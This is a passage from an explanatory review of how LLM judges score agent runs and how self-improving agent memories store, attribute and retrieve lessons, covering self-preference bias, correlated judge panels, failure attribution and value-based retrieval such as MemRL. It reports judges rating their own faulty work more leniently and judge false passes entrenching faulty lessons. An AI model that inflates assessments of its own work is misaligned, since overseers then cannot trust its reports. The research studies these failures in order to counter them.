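Now give the same judge a harder batch in which only 20 runs succeed. It passes 18 good runs and 24 bad ones, so 57% of the passed runs are failures. The judge hasn't changed, but there are now more failures for it to pass by mistake. If p is the share of runs that succeed, r the share of successes that the judge passes and f the share of failures that it passes, then the share of failures among the passed runs is

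(1 − p)f / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This calculation explains why the Universal Verifier's precision on the outside runs in Rosset's data works out at only a little over 60%, even though it passed just 8% of failures. The published accuracy figures imply that only about one in six of those runs had succeeded. If slightly more than half had succeeded, as in the in-house set, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 92%.

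A developer who tests a judge on easy tasks and then uses it on hard ones can therefore get far more false passes than expected. This is a problem for a memory system, because people most want agents to learn on tasks where they usually fail. PraisonAI would be especially vulnerable because it stores high-scoring outputs as examples.

The judge's rejections become more reliable as success gets rarer. It rejects 46 runs in the first batch, of which 4 (9%) were good, and 58 in the second, of which 2 (3%) were good. So when agents mostly fail, the system has more reason to learn from a rejected run than to copy a passed one. But the judge can be right that a run failed and wrong about why, and the suggestion it writes depends on why the run failed.

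### Does a judge go easy on its own work?

Researchers have doubted models' self-judgement since about the time Reflexion appeared. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models trying to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often failed to improve, and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. According to Khullar and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. In 2025, Tsui and colleagues found that models corrected errors from other sources but failed to correct identical errors in their own output.

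A judge may give its own work a high score because the work is good or because it scores all work leniently, so a high score doesn't by itself show bias. To account for this, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, considered only criteria that an output had failed. They measured how often a judge wrongly marked such criteria as met in its own outputs, then divided that rate by its average rate for outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

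Two of their benchmarks had criteria that a program could check, so the right verdict wasn't a matter of taste. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. The GPT-5 figure needs care because GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of all criteria. It rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest rate of false passes on its own code can produce a huge ratio. One large Qwen model had a ratio below 1, but its interval included 1, which would mean no bias. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple instructions such as using no commas, most ratios were only slightly above 1. GPT-5's was 1.47, but its interval also included 1.

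Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, where GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference on IFEval.

Self-preference raises the number of false passes in a pipeline where one model does all the work and all the judging. It doesn't favour one agent over another, because every output comes from the same model. Some of these false passes may occur because the model misreads a coding problem when it writes the program, then misreads it the same way when it checks the program.

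Khullar and colleagues studied a different effect, which depends on whether a model judges its work in the same conversation that produced it. They had models write code patches and then rate them, either in that conversation or in a new one that presented the patch as a user's message. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. It was 0.99 in the new conversation, 0.92 when the model rated the patch in its next turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings of incorrect patches rose most. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch did not produce this effect, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it.

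The bias was much weaker or absent when the model rated code that another model had written. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of other models' mistakes may therefore conclude that it works well, and later discover that it misses its own mistakes.

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears, usually first or second in a pair. Researchers measure it by swapping the order and seeing whether the winner changes. The bias can't arise in this form when a judge grades one run at a time, but it could matter in a system like ExpeL, where a model writes insights by comparing failed and successful attempts.

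Length bias is a preference for longer answers, and it can affect a judge even when it sees only one answer. A test for it would pad an output without adding anything useful and check whether the score rises. In agent runs, the number of steps is a further complication. Xue and colleagues found that failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as successful ones for three of their six agents. A judge could therefore be fairly accurate by rejecting long runs without understanding what happened in them, but it would also reject runs that were long because the agent was careful. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests judges that can use tools, includes long successes and short failures among its office tasks to prevent this shortcut.

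### What the usual remedies leave behind

Using a different model as the judge removes the most direct form of self-preference. A model from another family is preferable, because Pombal and colleagues also found judges favouring models from their own family. But models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product data, measured how strongly the errors of 21 judge configurations were correlated. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and only about a third lower, at 0.34, between judges from different families, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. The new judge may also be more lenient or stricter than the old one, which would change what goes into memory for reasons unrelated to bias.

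A fresh context is easy to set up and addresses the effect that Khullar and colleagues found. But it gives the model no knowledge that the agent lacked, so the same model can still accept the same wrong figure.

Tools can supply the missing knowledge. Shi and colleagues compared ordinary judges with judges that could search the web, query a database or operate the program that the agent had used. On 516 runs, access to tools and the environment raised the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.13, but only to 0.72. The judge still has to work out what to check, and it can misread what it finds. The researchers left out shopping and travel tasks because prices and availability change too quickly. A judge that checks a flight search the next morning may find a different fare, even if the agent reported the right one.

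Executable checks don't rely on a language model's opinion, but they test only what someone thought to write down. In *AgentRewardBench*, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks had 83.8% precision, better than every model judge, but only 55.9% recall. One check expected the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the right park. Mohammadi's rule checker sometimes made the opposite error and missed real faults. It caught every fault of four kinds but none of the invented promises, because no rule covered the text of the reply. When a model writes its own checks, it can also build its misunderstanding into the test, as Reflexion's false passes on MBPP showed.

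Several judges can vote, which would work very well if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 people had labelled each item. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

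n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide as much information as 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items in the main dataset, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

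These were text-classification tasks with some ambiguity, so the exact figures may not carry over to agent runs, but the general result also appears in other work. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten open models is equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and finds that differences in family, prompt style or training don't explain the shared errors. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

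The evidence is less clear on whether a panel beats a single judge. In Kohli's tests the best single judge matched or outperformed the panel, while in *SynthAVE* the panel beat every member. But Kohli needed human labels to identify the best judge, and a developer without them might pick a poor one. A panel offers some protection against that and against self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from five model families reduced self-preference, though some remained. Asking the same model several times helps much less. Mohammadi used the majority of three verdicts from the step-checking judge, which tripled the number of calls without any measurable gain.

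### Choosing a judge for a memory

How strict the judge should be depends on how the system uses its verdicts. If the system stores successful runs for later agents to imitate, false passes do the most harm, so a strict judge is usually better, even though it rejects some good examples. If the system stores criticism of every run, as CrewAI's old design did, a strict judge can also do harm. When it wrongly rejects a sound brief, it still gives a reason, and the system may pass that reason to next week's run as advice.

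A judge that does well in published comparisons may not be the best one for scoring runs in a memory pipeline. Wang and colleagues found that a judge's precision did not predict how well it would rank agents, whereas its F1 score predicted this closely. A judge that balances precision and recall is therefore the better choice for comparing agents. For keeping a clean store of examples, precision is the first thing to check, and it should be measured at a success rate close to the pipeline's own.

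Some judges return a probability, so the developer can move the pass threshold to get fewer false passes or fewer rejected successes, usually with more of the other. *To Jev or Not to Jev* recommends choosing the threshold for the intended use. In its comparison, the small specialised model Kev-4B had the highest recall (88.0%) and the lowest precision (65.3%) at the default threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold would normally remove some of those false passes but reject more successes.

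To set a sensible threshold, a developer needs runs that people have labelled, preferably from the same pipeline. A hundred labelled runs are enough to expose a bad judge but leave a lot of uncertainty about a good one. In a check of this size in *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for generating computer-use data, people agreed with the judge on 87 of 100 runs (95% interval 79% to 92%). Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be 3.6%. At that rate, about 45% of the judge's warnings would be wrong if only 5% of real runs contained a fault.

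## How does a judged run become a lesson, and for which agent?

Even when a judge scores a run correctly, the system can store a bad lesson from it. Say the copper brief reports that warehouse stocks fell when they had risen, and the judge rightly gives it 3 out of 10. To turn that score into a lesson, a model has to work out which decision led to the mistake, what the agent should have done instead, and when that advice applies.

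The model can get the cause, the remedy or the scope wrong. It might attribute an error to careless writing when the researcher had misread a table. It might find the right cause but suggest a remedy that no agent can act on, such as "be more careful with figures". Or it might turn a sensible remark about stock tables into a rule for all sources, so the researcher wastes searches confirming dates that don't matter.

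### Tracing a result back to a decision

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems*, describe a method that covers cause, remedy and scope. The team, which works at IBM, calls its lessons tips and sorts them into three kinds:

- A strategy tip records good practice from a run that went smoothly. For example, before checking out of an online shop, confirm that the cart, delivery address and payment method are all in place.
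- A recovery tip comes from a run in which the agent hit an error and got past it. If checkout fails because there is no payment method, add one before trying again.
- An optimization tip comes from a run that succeeded wastefully. To empty a cart, use the single command for this instead of removing the items one by one.

Before writing a tip, a model sorts the agent's reasoning into analysis, planning, validation and reflection, and decides how the run turned out. If a test has already determined the outcome, the model uses that result. Otherwise it infers the outcome from signs in the agent's reasoning, such as a remark that something has gone wrong, but there may be no such sign if the agent never notices its mistake.

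The model then works backwards from the outcome, because a failure at step 15 may result from a decision at step 3. It looks for an immediate cause, a proximate cause and a root cause. In the checkout example, the immediate cause might be that the shop rejected an order without a payment method. The proximate cause would be that the agent decided to start the checkout without looking at the payment settings, and the root cause would be that it assumed the account was ready to use.

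The stored tip includes concrete steps and a trigger, such as "when checkout or payment operations fail". It also links to the run it came from, so a developer can check whether the tip is fair. The model can also write a more general version, in this case to check all prerequisites before starting any operation that has them.

Tips about a whole task may not transfer well to other tasks, so the method can also split a trajectory into subtasks and write tips for each. A tip about logging in to Spotify can then help with a task that starts with logging in to a phone app.

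The IBM team tested the method on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out everyday tasks in simulated apps. GPT-4.1 both acted as the agent and wrote the tips. The agent completed 69.6% of new tasks without tips and 73.2% with subtask tips that a model had selected for each task. AppWorld groups variants of a task, usually three, into a scenario and counts the scenario as complete only if the agent completes every variant. With the tips, the share of scenarios completed rose from 50.0% to 64.3% overall, and from 19.1% to 47.6% among the hardest.

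These percentages fit a test of 168 tasks in 56 scenarios, so the gains amount to about six tasks and eight scenarios. The agent completed 10 of the 21 hardest scenarios with the tips, up from 4 without them. But the tips slightly lowered its score on the easy practice tasks, from 100% to 94.4%.

Fang, Isahagian and colleagues don't say whether the model used AppWorld's verdicts when it wrote the tips or inferred the outcomes itself, so the result may not apply to a memory built from the model's own judgments. They also didn't compare their tips with tips written without tracing causes, so simpler advice from the same runs might have worked just as well.

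### What agents learn when they mostly fail

The agent in the AppWorld tests could already complete 87% of the tasks in one practice set and 77% in the other, so it had many good runs to learn from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents with no good runs to learn from. For each model, they collected tasks it had failed three times in a row. The agent started with an empty memory and worked through these tasks one at a time. After a failure, the model reviewed the trajectory and updated the memory. The researchers used the benchmark's verdicts to keep the occasional success out of the memory, but they didn't show the agent the verdicts or the correct answers, so it didn't know that it was learning only from failures.

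The study tried this with three existing systems. ReasoningBank stores short reasoning strategies, SkillOpt edits a document of instructions, and Evo-Harness maintains general guidance along with procedures for recurring kinds of task. The tasks included household chores in ALFWorld, customer service in τ²-Bench-Verified, shopping in WebShop and work on several websites in WebArena-Verified. The study covered ten models but did not test every model with every system.

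The researchers measured repair by letting the agent retry a failed task once with its updated memory, and generalisation by testing it on separate tasks it had never seen. The agents repaired some of their failures but rarely improved much on new tasks, and some got worse. On the four WebArena websites, they recovered between 3.5% and 15.4% of the failed tasks, but most finished at or below their starting score on new ones. The smallest Qwen3.5 model fell from 25.9% to 7.4% on the Reddit site, although this was a drop from only seven tasks to two. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest OpenAI model in the study, fell from 31.1% to 23.8% on WebShop. Extending the ALFWorld sequence to 800 tasks didn't lead to sustained gains either.

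Qwen3.5-27B with SkillOpt was one of the exceptions, rising from 21.6% to 32.2% on WebShop. SkillOpt adopts an edit only if it improves the agent's score on a separate set of validation tasks, an outside check that the other two systems lacked.

Three annotators then compared lessons with the trajectories they came from and looked for four kinds of error.

- False success means crediting something that contributed to the failure. An agent in ALFWorld had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and ran out of steps looking for the lamp. The stored lesson praised its search and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.
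- Misattribution means missing the real cause or inventing one. An agent had to open a shop's "Cabinets, Racks & Shelves" page, but settled for "Racks, Shelves & Drawers" as close enough. Its lesson was to check the filters and navigation links to confirm the current page. The agent already knew which page it was on, and its mistake was to accept the wrong one.
- Distortion means losing a condition or adding certainty. In WebShop, an agent must click "Back to Search" before it can start a new search from a results page. The lesson became a rule to click it on every results page, which would stop the agent from opening any product.
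- Harmful guidance turns a bad judgement into an instruction that can cause more failures. After a customer failed to find a phone setting, an agent stored the advice to transfer a customer to a human after three failed explanations.

The table shows how often the annotators found each error in updates from Evo-Harness, the only system for which they reviewed two models. An update could have more than one error.

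| Environment | Model | False success | Misattribution | Distortion | Harmful guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 29.9% | 38.6% | 31.5% | 36.2% |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.2% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 23.9% |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | 27.9% | 44.2% | 34.9% | 32.6% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.7% | 39.0% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| WebShop | Qwen3.5-27B | 28.2% | 32.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |
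| WebShop | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.7% | 24.6% | 26.2% | 23.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol made fewer errors than Qwen in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but still got the cause wrong in at least a quarter of its updates. Qwen's highest error rate was in ReasoningBank, where it misattributed 53.2% of the customer-service failures.

The advice about transferring customers shows how one of these errors can affect later runs. In two of them, the agent cited the lesson and transferred the customer without trying every possible repair. In one case, the customer couldn't find the menu items because the agent had been reading out the names of internal diagnostic functions. Both runs failed. The researchers didn't repeat them without the lesson, so they can't be sure the agent would have succeeded otherwise.

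Incorrect lessons explain only part of the poor generalisation. When Zhao, Zhang and colleagues kept only lessons that people had verified as correct, the agents fixed slightly more of their old failures in all five setups. But in four of the five, the agents' final scores on new tasks were no better than without memory. The correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task. Reflexion's note about the lamp on desk 1 had the same limitation.

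The researchers also gave Qwen3.5-27B more to learn from. Showing it the benchmark's verdict on each failure, sometimes with a list of the requirements it had missed, helped a little. So did letting it go back into the environment to investigate what had gone wrong. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more. A supply of good runs may therefore improve a memory more than a more accurate judge would. However, the successful runs came from different and easier tasks, and an agent may learn more from easier tasks for reasons unrelated to success.

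This is a problem for self-judged systems on hard tasks, where a judge's rejections are more reliable than its passes. Lessons from rejected runs seem to transfer poorly. Lessons from successful runs would transfer better, but real successes are hard to distinguish from false passes. The study avoided this problem because it used the benchmark to identify successful runs.

### Who put the wrong figure in the brief?

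In a pipeline, the model that writes the lesson also has to decide which agent made the mistake. On 26 January, the researcher in the copper crew looks up warehouse stocks in a table with a column for each month. It reads the December column by mistake and notes that stocks fell 8%, when the January column shows a rise of 5%. The writer opens the brief with the fall. The reviewer corrects some grammar and passes it on. A judge with web access discovers the error and fails the brief, which is the correct verdict. But the judge found the false statement in the writer's text, so it faults the writer. The system stores this lesson for the writer:

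> Verify all warehouse figures before including them in the brief.

The writer works from the researcher's notes and can't search the web. Next Monday it can follow this advice only by leaving out the stock figures or hedging them, so the brief gets worse. Meanwhile, nothing stops the researcher from reading the wrong column again. The system should have stored a lesson for the researcher:

> If a table of stocks or prices covers several dates, take the figure for the latest date and write that date beside it in the notes.

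The reviewer might need a lesson too, such as sending back any figure that has no date. Either agent could have prevented the error, and two people reading the log might reasonably blame different ones. This problem is called failure attribution, and researchers often settle it by convention. In AFTraj, a benchmark for it, the correct answer is the first turn at which something went wrong, which here would be the researcher agent's.

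Language models are not very good at failure attribution. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple baseline in which a model goes through each log one step at a time. On Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from multi-agent systems, the baseline was used with three models and named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within three steps in about 60% of runs. *DeFA* and other recent methods aim to improve on this, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it compared was still much less accurate at identifying steps than agents.

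At these rates, a system that wrote one lesson per failure would send more than half of them to the wrong agent. The system also has to identify the step that went wrong. The copper researcher may have taken 40 steps, and a model can't write the lesson about table columns without finding the faulty one. A slightly wrong prediction might still be good enough if the neighbouring steps concern the same table, but in *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which used a small Qwen model, many predictions on the longer, hand-crafted systems were more than 30 steps off.

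Some methods find the failed step more accurately. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, have the model narrow down the part of the log where the failure occurred before it looks for the step. They report up to 24% better step accuracy than earlier methods. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTracer*, trained a small model to find the failed step and report that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18%. When they fed its diagnoses back to existing pipelines, performance improved by 4.8% to 14.2%. For a memory, this improvement is more useful than the comparison between models, because it shows that the diagnoses helped agents do their work.

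Published accuracy figures for failure attribution vary widely between tests. *AgenTracer* reported accuracy generally below 10% for leading reasoning models, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 scored between 56% and 59% in *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026). The audit used runs from *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When with 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), which trains its own attribution method on the benchmark, the creators of Who&When Pro replayed a successful run up to a certain step, injected an error, and kept the result only if the run then failed. Because the cause of each failure is known, nobody has to decide afterwards which agent to blame.

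However, models can recognise injected errors for the wrong reasons. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that looked at each step without seeing the task or the other steps. On 311 household runs from Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step every time. In these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error. Language models trained on the benchmark's answers scored almost 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. A developer who chose one of these models for its score would get many misplaced lessons from real runs.

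Xu and Gao report that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of naturally occurring failures in AFTraj. That is better than the Who&When figures suggest, but the sample had only 55 failures.

The three models also lost 42 to 46 points on the household runs when the log didn't include the agent's reasoning. Part of the drop is unsurprising, because the injected errors were mostly in the reasoning. Still, the result conflicts with the advice to hide an agent's reasoning from the judge. A system could avoid this conflict by using two separate calls. The grader would see only the evidence of what happened, and the lesson writer would get the verdict and the full trajectory.

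### When the fix isn't a lesson for the agent

Some failures come from the way the pipeline is set up. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, introduced MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. The published version explains that they developed it from 150 traces and then built a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated ones from seven frameworks. It has 14 kinds of failure in three categories, which *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes as follows:

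- System design issues include agents that depart from their task or role, and pipelines with no clear condition for stopping.
- Inter-agent misalignment covers breakdowns in coordination, for instance when an agent ignores what another has told it or a conversation restarts.
- Task verification covers missing or incorrect checks of the work.

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the three categories made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures in an analysis of just over 200 traces. These shares depend on which systems the researchers chose, so another pipeline could have a very different mix. But the categories help decide who should act on a failure. If a pipeline has no stopping condition, a developer can add one, which will be more dependable than giving the agents a lesson about stopping sooner.

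The copper brief went wrong partly because nobody checked the researcher's figure. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a forecasting pipeline, where later agents gave a confident probability without checking that the evidence passed to them had any substance. In another case, agents criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared. The pressure came from the group, so the developer could have the agents submit their forecasts before seeing anyone else's. A lesson telling the minority agent to hold its position would leave that pressure in place.

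The fault may also be in the stored guidance. One test case in *TRACE* (2026) has an outdated skill file, a document of instructions that an agent consults. The file's limit for sending invoices through standard accounts payable is $50,000, but the company's current limit is $25,000. An agent given a $45,000 invoice follows the file and skips the required procurement review. A lesson writer that sees only the trajectory could easily blame the agent. If it then adds a lesson to check with procurement, the next agent will have two conflicting instructions. The proper remedy is to correct the limit in the file.

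### One agent, one role or the whole crew

Once the system has a lesson, it has to choose which agents get it. The lesson about table columns could go only to the copper researcher, to every agent with the researcher role, or to the whole crew.

If only the copper researcher gets the lesson, the researcher in an aluminium crew may make the same mistake. CrewAI's old memory kept lessons private in much the same way, because it looked up advice by task description and so normally returned it to the agent that did the same task. But a wrong lesson does less damage if it is private.

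Sharing lessons by role would help the aluminium researcher, who reads the same kind of table. It works less well when agents share a role name but do different work. A researcher in a legal crew may need the figure from the date of a contract, so "use the latest column" would be bad advice. A lesson shared by role must therefore state more carefully when it applies. Distortion removes this kind of condition, and it affected between a fifth and about a third of the updates that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

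If the whole crew gets the lesson, the writer and the reviewer will get advice in their prompts about tables they never open. But lessons about handovers should go to more than one agent. For example, if the researcher has to date every figure and the reviewer has to return undated ones, both should know the arrangement, or the reviewer may delete the dates as clutter.

A developer might also share every lesson with every agent because the system can't tell which ones were at fault. The right agent will then get the lesson, but so will all the others. Xu and Gao tested the equivalent strategy on Aegis, a benchmark for identifying the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When the answer had to name exactly the right agents, blaming everyone was correct 1.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 was correct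 20.7% of the time. Routing lessons by GPT-4.1's answers would therefore send most of them to at least one wrong agent or miss one that needed them.

Sharing is harder still when agents belong to different people or companies and can't see one another's records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST came from systems whose agents share a workspace, and adds failures specific to agents with private information, such as one agent never discovering what another can do. A lesson writer on one side can't trace a wrong figure through the other side's log, but it can still record that figures from that source need checking.

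There is little evidence on which of these arrangements works best. Fang, Isahagian and colleagues tested a single agent and left cross-agent blame and role-specific advice to future work. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks may not capture multi-agent interactions. A cautious developer could keep each new lesson private and share it only when the same mistake turns up elsewhere. The aluminium researcher would then get the lesson only after misreading a table, but a bad rule about copper tables would stay in the copper crew.

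## How are stored lessons chosen for a new run?

Once a lesson is filed under the right agent, the system has to decide whether to put it into the next prompt. It can include every lesson when there are only ten, but with several hundred, the useful one may get lost among advice about other tasks. Each lesson also gives the model more tokens to process at every step of the run, because the system resends the whole prompt each time the agent acts.

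### Matching words and meanings

The simplest method is to match the task description exactly, which CrewAI's old memory probably did. It won't return advice from an unrelated task, but it finds nothing if someone rewords the description.

Keyword search tolerates some rewording, because it ranks stored texts by the words they share with the new task. Stanford CS145's *Giving AI Agents a Long Memory* describes the standard algorithm, BM25, which gives more weight to words that are rare across the collection. In the copper crew's store, "warehouse" would get more weight than "brief". Keyword search finds exact names well, but it can miss a lesson about "inventories" when the task mentions "stocks".

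Embeddings can find that lesson, because a model computes similar lists of numbers for texts with similar meanings. A common way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and is lower for texts with less in common.

The developer also has to choose which texts to compare. The lesson "Take the figure for the latest date" doesn't resemble the task it came from, "Write a one-page brief on this week's copper market". An IBM system described in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the new task with the task that produced the lesson. This works only if the store still records which task each lesson came from after merging lessons.

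A lesson that is similar to the new task isn't always useful. In the IBM tests, the average similarity between a task and its retrieved lessons was 0.463 for tasks that improved and 0.468 for tasks that got worse.

### CrewAI's weighted ranking

CrewAI's current memory adds two other signals to similarity. It scores each stored record as

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.3 × recency + 0.2 × importance

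These are the default weights, which developers can change. Each signal runs from 0 to 1:

- Similarity is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the distance between the embeddings of the query and the record.
- Recency is 0.5 raised to the power (age / half-life). With the default half-life of 30 days, a new record gets 1, a 30-day-old record 0.5 and a 60-day-old record 0.25.
- Importance is a rating that a language model normally gives the record when the framework stores it.

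The copper writer might have learned two lessons from an editor's comments. Lesson A, to give the period for every price change, is eight weeks old. Lesson B, to keep the opening under 50 words, is from last week. The similarity and importance values below are invented.

| Lesson | Similarity | Recency | Importance | Score, default weights | Score, knowledge-base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
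| A: give the period | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| B: short opening | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.57 |

With the default weights, lesson B comes first. The weights CrewAI suggests for a store of architectural decisions (0.5 for similarity, 0.1 for recency and 0.4 for importance) put lesson A well ahead. CrewAI also suggests a half-life of 180 days for such a store, which would widen the gap. Neither set of weights is based on evidence about which lesson improves the brief.

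The factor with the largest weight does not always decide the order. Similarity has the largest default weight, but the two lessons are almost equally similar to the task, so similarity separates their scores by only 0.025, while recency separates them by 0.17.

The model rates a lesson's importance before any later run has used it, and CrewAI's documentation describes no step that adjusts the rating based on results. Lesson A would keep its importance of 0.90 even if it made the brief worse every Monday. Recency doesn't measure usefulness either. The advice to give the period for a price change will be just as good in December, when its recency score will be close to zero.

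By default, CrewAI uses a model to break task descriptions of 200 characters or more into narrower queries, and it can search again if confidence in the results is low. This may find more relevant lessons, but it still doesn't use any information about whether they helped.

### MemRL: values learned from outcomes

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, give each memory a value that changes with use. A memory consists of an embedding of the task it came from, the stored experience, and a value Q, which starts at 0. The experience is a procedure if the run succeeded and a reflection on what went wrong if it failed. After each new run, the system updates every memory that was in the prompt:

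Q_new = Q_old + α(r − Q_old)

Here r is the reward for the run and α is the learning rate, which the team set to 0.3. The new value is therefore 70% old value and 30% latest reward. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, three successes in a row raise a new memory's value to 0.30, 0.51 and then 0.66. A failure after that lowers it to 0.16.

The paper proves that a memory's stored value for a given task approaches, on average, the expected reward for using it on that task, assuming that the agent's model, the evaluator's criteria and the mix of tasks stay the same. After ten updates, about 3% of the initial error remains on average. But the value keeps fluctuating because each new result always counts for 30%. Its variance can remain as high as α / (2 − α), or 18%, of the variance of the rewards. If runs with a memory succeed half the time, its true value is 0, but the stored value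 will typically be about 0.4 too high or too low. The system could easily rank that memory above one whose runs succeed 60% of the time.

MemRL chooses memories in two stages:

1. It discards memories whose original task isn't similar enough to the new one, and keeps the 5 or 10 most similar of the rest, depending on the benchmark. If none qualify, the agent works without memory.
2. It ranks the remaining candidates by (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q, with λ = 0.5, and puts the top 3 or 5 into the prompt. It first converts both numbers to z-scores, which measure how far each is from the average. This prevents one signal from dominating just because its numbers vary more.

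Of the five values of λ that Zhang and colleagues tried, 0.5 worked best. Ranking by Q alone made performance erratic.

In the main experiment, the agents worked through the same tasks ten times. On the last pass they completed 77.2% on average, compared with 63.1% without memory and 73.6% with Memp, the system for storing procedures. Because the tasks repeat, agents can score higher by memorising solutions. The paper attributes the rise from 35.7% to 57.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, to this memorisation.

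The tests on new tasks are more informative. Across four benchmarks, agents completed 70.9% of tasks without memory, 76.5% with ordinary similarity retrieval and 79.4% with MemRL. Similarity retrieval alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain, and MemRL added roughly three points. On the household chores in ALFWorld, MemRL raised the score from 95.0% to 97.9%, a difference of four tasks out of 140.

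A high Q doesn't prove that a memory helped. All memories in the prompt get the same reward, and the system never checks whether the run would have succeeded without them. A memory retrieved mainly for easy tasks will get a high Q even if it has no effect. In one of the paper's cases, an agent had failed to set up a user account correctly, and in its reflection it blamed commands that printed nothing. No output from such commands usually means they worked, so this explains little. Yet 44 of the 48 runs that used the reflection succeeded. Its advice to verify each command may have helped, or the tasks may have been easy anyway.

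The rewards in these experiments came from answer keys, code tests and simulators. If a model judged the runs instead, Q would approach the judge's average verdict. For example, a judge might pass 90% of successful runs and 30% of failed ones, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. If runs with one lesson succeed 50% of the time and runs with another succeed 60% of the time, the lessons' Q values would approach 0.60 and 0.66. The judge's errors shrink the difference from 0.10 to 0.06, but the lesson with the higher success rate still has the higher value.

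The ranking can change if the judge's error rate depends on the lesson. Say a third lesson makes the writer sound more certain, and the judge then passes 70% of its failed runs. Even if only 40% of runs with that lesson succeed, the lesson's value approaches 0.78, the highest of the three. More runs won't correct this, because the value converges on the judge's pass rate rather than the actual success rate. Zhang and colleagues warn that false passes can quickly entrench high values and spread faulty behaviour.

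Replacing the judge with a stricter one would help only gradually. The values of regularly used lessons would adjust after about ten runs, but rarely used lessons would keep their inflated values from the old judge.

### Memory as Belief: values with uncertainty

MemRL's value doesn't record how many results it is based on. A memory that has succeeded once in one attempt is much less certain than one that has succeeded 97 times in 100. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, represent this uncertainty with a probability distribution. Their system, BEAM, describes how likely a memory is to help with a task as

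v ~ Beta(a, b)

where a reflects the evidence that it helps and b the evidence that it doesn't. The mean is a / (a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as evidence accumulates. With no evidence, BEAM starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a system simply added one to a for each success and one to b for each failure, one success in one attempt would give a mean of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.24. For 97 successes in 100, the mean would be 0.96 and the standard deviation 0.02.

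BEAM predicts a and b with a small trained model, the estimator, instead of keeping simple counts. The estimator reads both the task and the memory, so the same memory can have different values for different tasks. The paper's example is advice to use a recursive search, which can work on a small programming problem but fail on a large one with tight limits. The agent's own model stays fixed, but the estimator's weights change, so people can no longer read everything the system has learned.

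The system works as follows:

1. The estimator predicts a distribution for each candidate memory.
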